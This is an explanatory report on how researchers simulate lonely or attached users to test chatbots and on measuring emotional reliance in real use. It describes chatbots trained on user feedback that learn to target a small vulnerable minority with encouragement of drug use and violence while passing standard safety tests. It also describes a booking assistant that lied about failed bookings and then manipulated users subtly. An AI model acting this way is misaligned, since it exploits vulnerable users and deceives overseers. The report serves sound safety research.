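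The two studies measured different things, and the simulated conversations lasted at most ten exchanges rather than a month, so the contrast is only suggestive. Yan and colleagues warn against taking the small response as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe for people.

The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 17.8 percent with GPT-6-luna to 52.9 percent with OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate people. When Yan and colleagues added a fear of abandonment and a wish for closeness to the simulated users' instructions, the share rose by 24.0 percentage points with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the user. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

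## What simulated users written to be lonely or attached can show

Standard simulated users reveal little about how a chatbot treats attached people, so some researchers instruct the language model that plays the user to act lonely, attached or dependent. They then either test how finished chatbots respond to this simulated user or train a chatbot on its feedback.

### Training on users who reward harm

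Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users were "gameable": a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The users' preferences stayed fixed in these experiments, so the chatbot could only exploit what they already rewarded.

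In the main setting, users bring a problem such as gambling, drinking or overspending to a chatbot therapist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of these users, each with an opening message and notes that the therapist had supposedly kept from earlier sessions. The notes on gameable users had to imply that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easily convinced by it, while the notes on the others implied that they were independent.

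The training method was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked as good or bad. Many other methods need two replies to the same message so that someone can compare them, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot rarely supply such pairs. Each round went as follows:

1. The current chatbot answered a new batch of simulated users.
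2. Another language model put itself in each user's place and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest played no part in training.
4. KTO made replies like the thumbs-up ones more probable and replies like the thumbs-down ones less probable.

The updated chatbot then started the next round with new users. It would learn, for example, from 100 good and 100 bad examples out of 1,600 conversations.

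The researchers scripted the users' preferences as well as their traits. In the overspending conversations, they told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and that the other users wanted the chatbot to tell them not to.

Before training, the chatbot behaved safely in this setting. When every user was gameable, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When only 2 percent were gameable, it still learned to encourage these behaviors in those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

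In one comparison, Pedro, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, asked whether a small dose would help him through the working week. A version of the chatbot trained with 10 percent gameable users told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

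The researchers had asked this version to write out its reasons before replying. For the dependent Pedro, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy." The remark is weak evidence that training had given it the goal of keeping users engaged. Training had rewarded it only for the rating of a single reply, not for return visits, and a model's written reasons may not reflect how it arrived at an answer.

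### Why 2 percent was enough

Suppose, with invented ratings, that gameable users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 4, while other users give encouragement a 2 and caution an 8. If 2 percent are gameable, a chatbot that cautions everyone earns an average of

0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92.

One that encourages only the gameable users earns

0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02.

The gain is tiny, but it costs nothing with the other 98 percent, so no other part of the reward pushes against it.

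In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training data is about Paris. By the same reasoning, a company with 100 million conversations a day could get plenty of examples from a group that accounts for 1 in 1,000 of them.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

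Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through widely used tests of toxicity and sycophancy, including whether a model changes a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely moved even when all users in training were gameable. With 2 percent gameable users, the therapy chatbot's scores did not differ from those of the untrained model. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies, just as the standard simulated users in the earlier example never triggered policy B's clinginess.

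Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped but did not solve the problem. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated from slightly indulgent replies, which passed the filter and earned higher ratings than cautious ones.

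In another setting, a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of booking, such as by questioning their travel plans. GPT-4o-mini often let this pass. This is the case in which filtering led to subtler manipulation, but it doesn't involve dependence, since any user can fall for a lie about a tool they cannot see. A filter that removes "Please don't leave" from a companion app's training data might similarly miss the "one more thing" hook, but nobody has shown this in the therapy setting.

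### Recognizable cues and scripted approval

Policy B was a thought experiment, but Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce such a policy, one that finds a rare group of users and harms them while treating everyone else well. They found that harmful behaviour increased in several small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. There is little reason to think that more capable models would be worse at telling users apart.

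The experiment assumes, however, that dependent people are easy to recognize and that they reward harmful replies. The first assumption matters more than it may seem. With the invented ratings above, encouragement pays only if the chance *P* that the user is gameable satisfies

9*P* + 2(1 − *P*) > 4*P* + 8(1 − *P*),

which means *P* must be above about 0.55. Suppose that 90 percent of gameable users write something needy and 5 percent of other users do too. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the chance that a needy message comes from one of them is

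0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27,

and encouragement doesn't pay. It would pay if only 0.5 percent of other users wrote such messages, because the chance would then be about 0.79. A rare group is therefore at risk mainly when its members stand out clearly, as they did when the chatbot could read a description of their character.

In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers removed all differences between the two groups' opening messages and notes. The chatbot had to infer which type of user it was talking to during the conversation, and it made mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others. Less distinctive cues would thus spread the harm to ordinary users, but would also make it easier for standard tests to detect.

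Real attached users may be easier to recognize than simulated ones. One user of Claude told it "you are my oxygen", and a chatbot would probably recognize attachment in a message like that. Months of shared history would give it even more evidence.

The second assumption has less support. A person who is overdependent on a chatbot and easily convinced by it could be talked out of overspending as easily as into it. The simulated users rewarded encouragement because a separate instruction said they wanted it. In another follow-up, the researchers gave gameable users a liking for red and the others a liking for blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described that way. The results would therefore have been much the same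 whatever trait the researchers had attached to the scripted approval, and they provide little evidence about dependence itself.

Williams and colleagues reply that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users rewards harmful behaviour in some settings. That is plausible, since people often like validation and may rate a reply before its bad effects appear. In real thumbs-up data from Claude, users also seem to approve sometimes of replies that mislead them. The researchers did not use real users, partly because it would be hard to justify repeatedly training a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it harms them. It is still unclear whether emotionally dependent people belong to the minority that rewards harm.

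### Testing chatbots with an escalating user

Other researchers use scripted users to test chatbots that companies have already released. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four characters, including a computer-science student with a homework question and a recently widowed retiree named Ray. Each conversation starts with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 exchanges, the characters increasingly treat the chatbot as a mind, as someone they love, or as the one they rely on for decisions. In some conversations they do all three, and in a control condition they do none.

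The attached characters begin by saying the chatbot is easy to talk to. Later they ask whether it would call them friends, and near the end they tell it something close to "I love you". If the chatbot suggests talking to other people, the simulated user may acknowledge the advice but must keep escalating. The simulated user can stop early only if the chatbot has clearly and repeatedly declined, or has gone along so completely that nothing is left to ask for.

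The researchers collected 800 conversations with eight chatbots. Two language models scored every reply on seven kinds of behaviour, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the bond. The main judge, also Claude Sonnet 4, gave average scores ranging from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for Grok 3 Fast. Escalating in all three ways at once significantly raised the overall score of every chatbot except the two Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective."

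A Claude model thus played the user and was the main judge in a test that Claude models won. Favouritism by the judge probably doesn't explain the ranking, because the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order. But the size of any effect is less trustworthy than the ranking. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, which raised the scores in the control conversations and made the effects look smaller. The worst chatbot's average score was 2.4 times the best chatbot's when GPT-5.2 judged, and 7.1 times when Claude did. The two judges also reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 comparisons between escalating and control conversations.

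Regardless of size, chatbots from the same company scored much more like one another than like chatbots from other companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences come from companies' training choices. If so, other developers could probably reduce the problem, though the test does not show which choices matter.

### Dependence combined with delusion

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, studied a more extreme group. They derived 30 fictional people from 40 publicly reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. The delusions had three themes: belief that the AI is sentient, emotional dependence on it, and belief in a spiritual mission. Each person grew more distressed over 16 exchanges, and the danger of self-harm or harm to others came up in the last four.

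Each simulated user also had a counterpart with the same background and distress but no delusion. Simulated users are particularly well suited to this comparison, because researchers cannot find two real people who differ only in one belief.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to the simulated users who had them. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. In the critical last exchanges, OLMo-3-7B referred the user to help at least once in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion, but in 22 percent of those with one.

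When asked to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognized it about equally often in both versions. In the conversations with delusions, they were less likely to act on it after accepting the user's premises for several exchanges in a row, whereas in those without delusions, accepting the premises was associated with slightly more offers of help. A chatbot that passes a test of recognizing distress could therefore still fail to help a dependent user after a long conversation.

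These figures combine all three themes. Chatbots reinforced harm most in the one about spiritual delusions, so the figures may overstate the problem for emotional dependence. Most attached users are not deluded, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat them.

### Varying the chatbot or the user's psychology

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) varied the chatbot instead of the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 short conversations covering 16 chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, validating the user's feelings or calling the user "my darling". The simulated users had hobbies and moods, but the researchers did not write them as lonely or attached.

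In two studies, people read the conversations and rated the chatbots. The first study had 628 raters in the US, and the second had 3,646 in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria. Companionship behaviours made the chatbots slightly less likeable and less trusted as a source of information. Claims of a romantic relationship with the user were among the behaviours that put raters off most consistently. Participants in the UK trial, however, talked to the chatbot themselves and found the relationship-seeking versions more likeable. Being called "my darling" may please an attached user even if it puts off someone reading the conversation. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for the reactions of attached users. A developer who used these ratings as a reward in training might remove the warmth that attached users value, or wrongly conclude that this warmth doesn't influence anyone.

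*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each simulated user as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. The researchers drew the networks from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which they expanded into 3,096 patient profiles.

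One model, the Observer, turns a profile into a network, and another, the Actor, plays the patient. To train the Actor, the researchers have the Observer reconstruct the network from the finished conversation. A conversation scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Some links start out hidden, and the patient may reveal them only when the conversation touches on them.

In repeated interviews based on the same short profile, these patients behaved in more varied ways than patients from three earlier simulators and stayed largely true to the profile. This variety is useful for testing because lonely people differ in what they want and what they conceal. But the training may encourage patients to exaggerate, because it rewards them for displaying their psychology clearly enough for the Observer to read it. A real person can be very lonely for months without showing it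 much.

### How far people checked the simulated users

| Work | Source of the user's traits | Check by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Written character notes and scripted ratings | No real users |
| Singh and colleagues | Instructions to escalate, arranged by turn | No human raters |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Fictional people based on 40 reported cases | Two raters with clinical training read a sample of the users' messages |
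| Anthis and colleagues | Random hobbies, moods and circumstances, without attachment | Readers compared how natural the chatbots seemed in simulated and 70 real conversations |
| Li and colleagues | Networks from 516 therapy cases | 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients |

None of these checks shows that an attached person would respond to a chatbot as the simulated user did. In the delusion study, raters judged whether a message showed the intended distress or delusion. They agreed well with the labels on distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately on delusion (0.57). This agreement confirms that the simulator followed its instructions, but a message can clearly express dependence even if no dependent person would write it.

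Sounding natural is a poor criterion for choosing simulated conversations. In a comparison by Anthis and colleagues, readers found the chatbots in simulated conversations more natural than those in real ones, mainly because the conversations that Replika users had posted on Reddit struck them as the least natural of all. Real intimacy with a chatbot can look odd to outsiders, so a developer who selected simulated conversations for naturalness might throw out the most realistic ones.

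The interviews with simulated patients are the most demanding check, because the professionals could ask follow-up questions and probably knew how real patients behave. The professionals gave SimAI's patients the highest average ratings for authenticity and realistic help-seeking. However, a patient talking to a therapist may behave differently from a companion-app user talking to a chatbot, and the professionals were judging plausibility rather than predicting behavior.

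### Attachment that develops and attachment in a script

A simulated user whose attachment is written into its prompt cannot show how attachment develops during a conversation, however convincing the user is. In CoMPASS, simulated users are instructed that their emotional patterns "are not developed or discovered through the interaction." In the delusion study, the user's distress rises on a fixed schedule, so even an excellent reply cannot calm the user.

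In the notation used earlier for a person's changing state, θ, scripted attachment depends only on the turn *t*:

θₜ = *g*(*t*).

Attachment that develops depends on the person's previous state and on what the chatbot did, its action *a*:

θₜ₊₁ = *f*(θₜ, *a*ₜ).

When simulated users follow a script, they are equally attached to every chatbot, however it behaves. So the test measures how a chatbot responds to attachment, but not whether it creates any. In CoMPASS, the scripted users do eventually give up if the chatbot keeps refusing, and 71 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 80 escalating conversations ended this way. But the refusals end the conversation without making the user any less attached.

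The difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose that one chatbot makes 1 percent of its users attached and responds harmfully to half of those, while another makes 10 percent attached and responds harmfully to a fifth. (These numbers are invented.) In a test with scripted users, the second chatbot looks much better, with a failure rate of 20 percent against 50. In real use it harms

0.10 × 0.2 = 2 percent

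of all its users, compared with

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent

for the first. A very warm chatbot with good rules for emergencies might fit the second description.

SimAI comes closer to simulating attachment that develops, since what a patient reveals depends on the conversation. But the conversation activates links that were in the network from the start. To study how bonds form, researchers would need a simulated user whose attachment grows or fades in response to the chatbot, at rates taken from real people. They could set those rates so that a simulated month reproduces the UK trial's result for separation distress, then check whether the simulation also predicts a result they had not used, such as how many people chose to say goodbye. A simulator that passed this check would still be unreliable for tactics the trial didn't test, such as pleading with users to stay.

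### Learning to exploit a caricature

Leaving attached people out of training or testing can hide exploitation. Writing them badly causes the opposite error, in which a chatbot learns to exploit a kind of person who does not exist. Take the earlier example in which a successful plea brings five more messages and a failed one costs one. If the prompt makes a simulated user so needy that it stays after 90 percent of pleas, each plea earns

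5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 4.4 messages

on average, and training will favour pleading. If real attached people stayed only 10 percent of the time, because they found the pleas embarrassing or had heard them before, each plea would lose

0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 messages.

The researcher would report that engagement training produces pleading when, with real people, it would remove it.

A chatbot can also learn to respond to the wrong cue, and the users who liked red show that the cue doesn't have to make sense. If simulated lonely users all write long, articulate confessions in their first message, the chatbot may learn to manipulate people who write long confessions. That policy wouldn't target real lonely people who write "hey" every night, but it might target a novelist asking for help with an emotional letter.

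This error is also dangerous in safety training. A developer might train a chatbot to be careful with simulated users who say they are dependent on it, and find that manipulation disappears from the tests. But the chatbot might have learned to be careful only with people who say so. The developer could test this by taking real conversations from attached people who agreed to share them, having the chatbot write the next reply, and checking whether training changed its behaviour as it did with the simulated users.

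### The case for unrealistic tests

Builders of these tests can reply that a screening test can be useful without being realistic. Singh and colleagues call their simulated users' behaviour "extreme by design". People who depend almost completely on a chatbot and have turned away from other people may be rare, but Singh and colleagues argue that a chatbot should not encourage such a person, whatever one thinks of AI companionship in general. Williams and colleagues likewise set out to show that manipulation can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does.

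This is a good reason to take a failed test seriously. If a chatbot tells Ray that he is never gone from its perspective, it has shown that it will say such things to someone who writes like him. Real users have written messages at least as intense. The developer can start fixing the fault without knowing how many people like Ray there are.

A pass is much weaker evidence. The chatbot may treat attached people well in general, or it may behave well only in these scripted conversations. A pass means even less once developers train their chatbots to do well on a published test, because a chatbot can then learn to recognize the test conversations. A model that can learn to treat 2 percent of its users badly can presumably also learn to reserve good behavior for the few who sound like Ray.

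## Measuring and limiting emotional reliance in real use

A chatbot that passes every test with simulated users may still leave some people dependent on it. To find out, researchers need data from real users, and collecting it can be intrusive or unkind. They may have to give people a version they suspect is harmful, or take away a companion that someone relies on.

### Four ways to test with real people

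The most direct method is to give randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot and follow them for months. Companies already run short A/B tests of this kind. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A user who is becoming dependent can score well on all three measures. A longer test would also measure loneliness, time with other people and how hard users find it to stop using the chatbot. It would have to follow up with people who quit, because otherwise a version that drives unhappy users away would seem less harmful than it is.

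Such tests need to be very large if strong attachment is rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the average share affected and *d* is the difference between the groups. Suppose 0.15 percent of users become strongly attached to one version and 0.20 percent to another. Then each group needs

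16 × 0.00175 × 0.99825 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 112,000 people.

The month-long part of the UK trial of warmer and colder chatbots had about 2,000 participants. A large company could easily find 112,000 users for each group, but university researchers could not, so they depend on companies to run the test or share the results.

Experimenting on users raises an ethical problem because some people get the worse version, usually without knowing they are in an experiment. A company can reduce this problem by removing a suspect feature instead of adding one. If it stops the "one more thing" hook for half of its users, nobody is worse off than before the test.

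Asking users later whether they approve of how much they use a chatbot is cheaper and less risky. Researchers could ask people when they sign up how much time they want to spend with a companion chatbot, and ask again after six months how they feel about the time they spent. Someone who planned on 20 minutes an evening, spends two hours and regrets it has a problem that would look like success in the usage figures. An attached user who is happy with the two hours is harder to interpret, because the relationship may have changed what they want. Former users are worth asking too, since they are less attached and have less reason to defend the relationship. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a company that links the answers to accounts would know which customers feel unable to stop.

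Pausing access to a companion chatbot can help distinguish dependence from fondness. A user who misses the companion for two days and then phones a friend is coping, but one who sleeps badly for two weeks may not be. The two-week break from AI assistants described earlier mostly involved people who used them for work. In a trial with companion users, the most dependent people would probably refuse to take part. Researchers could treat refusals as data, or ask how much money each person would want for a week without the companion.

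A pause is also the harshest of these methods. Some Replika users credit the app with preventing their suicide. A responsible study would therefore exclude people at risk, warn everyone in advance, offer human support and let participants resume at any time. But these precautions would exclude some of the people a sudden loss would hurt most, so the study would probably understate the harm.

Any of these tests can miss harm to a small group if researchers report only the average. They can report results separately for the heaviest or loneliest users, but they have to form these groups from information collected before the test. Otherwise, a chatbot version that encourages attachment could turn moderate users into heavy ones, and its heaviest 1 percent of users would no longer be comparable with the other version's. Companies already have records of earlier use, but they would have to ask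 customers about loneliness, which would leave them with a loneliness score for each customer unless an outside researcher kept the answers and passed on only group results.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint study with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI published its first estimate of how common such attachment is in October 2025. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share of users has not changed, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

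OpenAI's 0.15 percent estimate depends on how the company defines emotional reliance. Its guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment that interferes with real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In surveys, far more than 0.15 percent of people say they think of an AI as a friend. OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases, and that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, but OpenAI produced the prevalence figure itself.

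OpenAI also tests how its models respond to signs of emotional reliance. A language model grades the replies against the company's policy, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Such a grader can miss subtle manipulation, as GPT-4o-mini did when it filtered training data for the booking assistant. For the October 2025 update, clinicians compared 507 replies from the new GPT-5 model and GPT-4o, and found 42 percent fewer undesired replies from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of judgments across all the mental health topics they reviewed.

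The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, as reported in three OpenAI publications. The 2026 figures come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), and the November 2025 figures come from *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| Published | Type of test | Earlier model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations | 50% (GPT-5, August version) | 97% (GPT-5, October version) |
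| November 2025 | Difficult examples based on real use | 98.6% (GPT-5 Instant, October version) | 94.5% (GPT-5.1 Instant) |
| August 2026 | Simulated users who react to each reply | 98.9% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 96.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The figures can be compared only within each row. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 50 percent in October 2025 and 68.8 percent in November, so something about the test must have changed.

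Test results can also differ from measurements of real use. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the difficult conversations, at 78.5 percent compared with 81.2 percent. In A/B tests with real users, however, it gave fewer undesired replies about emotional reliance, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, while the A/B tests cover ordinary use, where undesired replies are so rare that most estimates are imprecise.

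The August 2026 test is the closest to the simulated users discussed earlier. The simulated users are adversarial, and the score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with the policy. A fall from 98.9 to 96.1 percent looks small, but it means that violations rose from 1.1 to 3.9 percent of messages. If violations were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies would rise from

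1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20 to 1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.55.

They probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real chances would be lower. OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable on emotional reliance and saw no increase in undesired replies in its online experiments. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test differed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test. The company has kept the test in later releases, including the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). All of these tests measure whether the chatbot's replies follow a policy, not whether users became more or less dependent.

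Outside testing has concentrated on emergencies. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organization, reported on more than 50,000 conversations in which simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 versions of models from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about real mental health conversations to make the simulations more realistic. A similar arrangement for emotional reliance would let outsiders check the companies' results.

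### Anthropic's standard for reliance

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably rely on Claude for that. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion.

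Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection is a better goal than high ratings or frequent use, but a single conversation rarely shows whether they would endorse it. The later surveys described above could test this. Anthropic's published research on disempowerment counts conversations that show attachment, without surveying users afterwards about their reliance.

### Finding reliance in companion conversations

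In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues examined how well researchers can recognize emotional overreliance from conversations alone. They used conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated, and removed 41 that were pure storytelling, leaving 114 conversations from 110 people.

Their taxonomy has two parts. The first lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as depending on the AI for comfort, letting it judge one's feelings, or claiming that only it can meet one's needs. The second lists 35 kinds of harm to the person, a particular relationship or their wider social life. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI. For example, a user's grief for a parent doesn't count just because they tell Replika about it.

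Three to five members of the research team coded each conversation by hand. Their agreement before discussing differences was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 out of 1. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2 percent of conversations and at least one harm in 10.5 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes a problem, so it would be wrong to conclude that 63 percent of these users were overreliant. The two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Just five conversations contained 61 percent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

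Some of the harms are debatable too. One woman expressed self-hatred after the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, which reminded her that she could not afford one, but the advice may well have been right. Other cases are clearer. When a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name, and he replied that he was completely heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. The taxonomy also includes dependence as both a behaviour and a harm, so the two parts partly overlap by definition.

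The researchers then tested whether three open language models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could find the behaviours automatically. They ran the models on their own computers to avoid sending intimate conversations to another company. They scored the models using F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the model finds. A perfect detector scores 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' minimum F1 of 0.70 and a second standard for accuracy on messages with and without the behaviour.

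| Behaviour | Messages in which it occurred | Conversations | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Depending on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Claiming that only it meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

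The models missed every example of the last two, which are arguably the clearest signs of dependence. The data contained hardly any examples, and compulsive use is easier to detect from when people open the app than from what they write. The detectors covered only the behaviours, not the harms.

The scores would also be lower in real use. In the test, one message in five showed the behaviour that the model was looking for. Take a detector that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of other messages. In this test, 80 percent of its flags would be right. But only about 1.4 percent of users' messages in the whole collection showed emotional dependence, and at that rate the share of correct flags would be

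0.014 × 0.8 ÷ (0.014 × 0.8 + 0.986 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19.

About four in five flags would be wrong. The real result might be somewhat better, because half of the other messages in the test showed a different reliance behaviour, which made them unusually easy to confuse with the target behaviour. It might also be worse, because the published scores are for the best of many set-ups tried on the same data.

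Because single flags are unreliable, Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur or get worse. If someone repeatedly asks the chatbot to judge their feelings, for example, it could first ask what they think. More intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. But the study offers little evidence about how patterns develop, since half of the chat histories with usable dates covered only a few hours. One of the researchers, Munmun De Choudhury, sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being and AI.

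### What the law requires

Four sets of rules apply, or were drafted to apply, to chatbots that people use for company. The table concerns their provisions for adults.

| Rules | Main provisions | Loneliness or dependence | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion is not human | Not covered | Not required |
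| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm, and disclosure where users might mistake the chatbot for a person | Not covered | Not required, but annual reports on crisis referrals start in July 2027 |
| China's draft measures on humanlike interactive services, December 2025 | Limits on designs that replace social contact or induce dependence, and a duty to let users leave | Dependence covered | Security assessments, including for services with many users |
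| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025 | A ban on exploiting certain vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm | Loneliness alone not covered | Not required |

New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The reminder might correct a user who believes a person is typing, but it would do little for the many attached users who already know that their companion is software. California's definition of a companion chatbot refers to meeting a user's "social needs", but the law's duties towards adults concern disclosure and suicide. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement. Neither state's companion law prohibits a chatbot from acting needy when a user says goodbye.

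The Chinese draft would bar providers from using continued interaction to obstruct a user who wants to leave, which seems to cover both "Please don't leave" and the "one more thing" hook. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, step in when they find extreme emotions or addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final text may differ.

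The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission excludes loneliness as such, on the grounds that anyone may experience it, but adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under a separate ban on manipulative techniques. That ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which would be hard to prove for a chatbot that makes many people slightly lonelier. Lonely users who are elderly or disabled have clearer protection, but because of their age or disability rather than their loneliness.

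### Detecting lonely users can help to target them

A system that identifies dependent users to protect them also produces a list of people who may be especially profitable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse these signals of dependence for personalization or to increase engagement. The Chinese draft would require providers to produce this information.

The therapy-chatbot experiment shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to exploit the list. In the earlier example with invented ratings, harmful encouragement paid only if the chance that a user was gameable exceeded 0.55, and a needy message alone raised it to just 0.27. Now suppose the chatbot can also see a flag from a detector that catches 80 percent of gameable users and wrongly flags 5 percent of others. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the needy message, the chance for a flagged user becomes

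0.27 × 0.8 ÷ (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

The flag would tip training towards exploiting the people it was meant to protect.

Even without a detector, a chatbot can often identify attached users from what they write. A detector adds more when users are reserved, or when the evidence is spread over months of conversations that the chatbot cannot access together. Refusing to build detectors would therefore prevent only some of the targeting of attached users, and it would leave companies and regulators unable to measure the rest.

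Companies can also keep measurements of dependence away from any system that learns from engagement. The team that measures dependence could work on a random sample, report only totals and delete the individual scores. If a company wants to act when a user is flagged as dependent, it could allow only changes that make the chatbot less insistent, such as ending conversations promptly when the user says goodnight. An auditor could check this by withholding the change from a random share of flagged users. If flagged users who get the change spend more time with the chatbot than those who do not, the company would need to explain why.

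A company does not need to detect which users are lonely to stop tactics such as the needy farewell. It can let everyone leave at the first goodbye, and no user has to reveal anything to benefit. A single rule works less well for warmth, which helps some people and may make others dependent. A rule strict enough to protect those at risk of dependence would take away some of the warmth that helps others.
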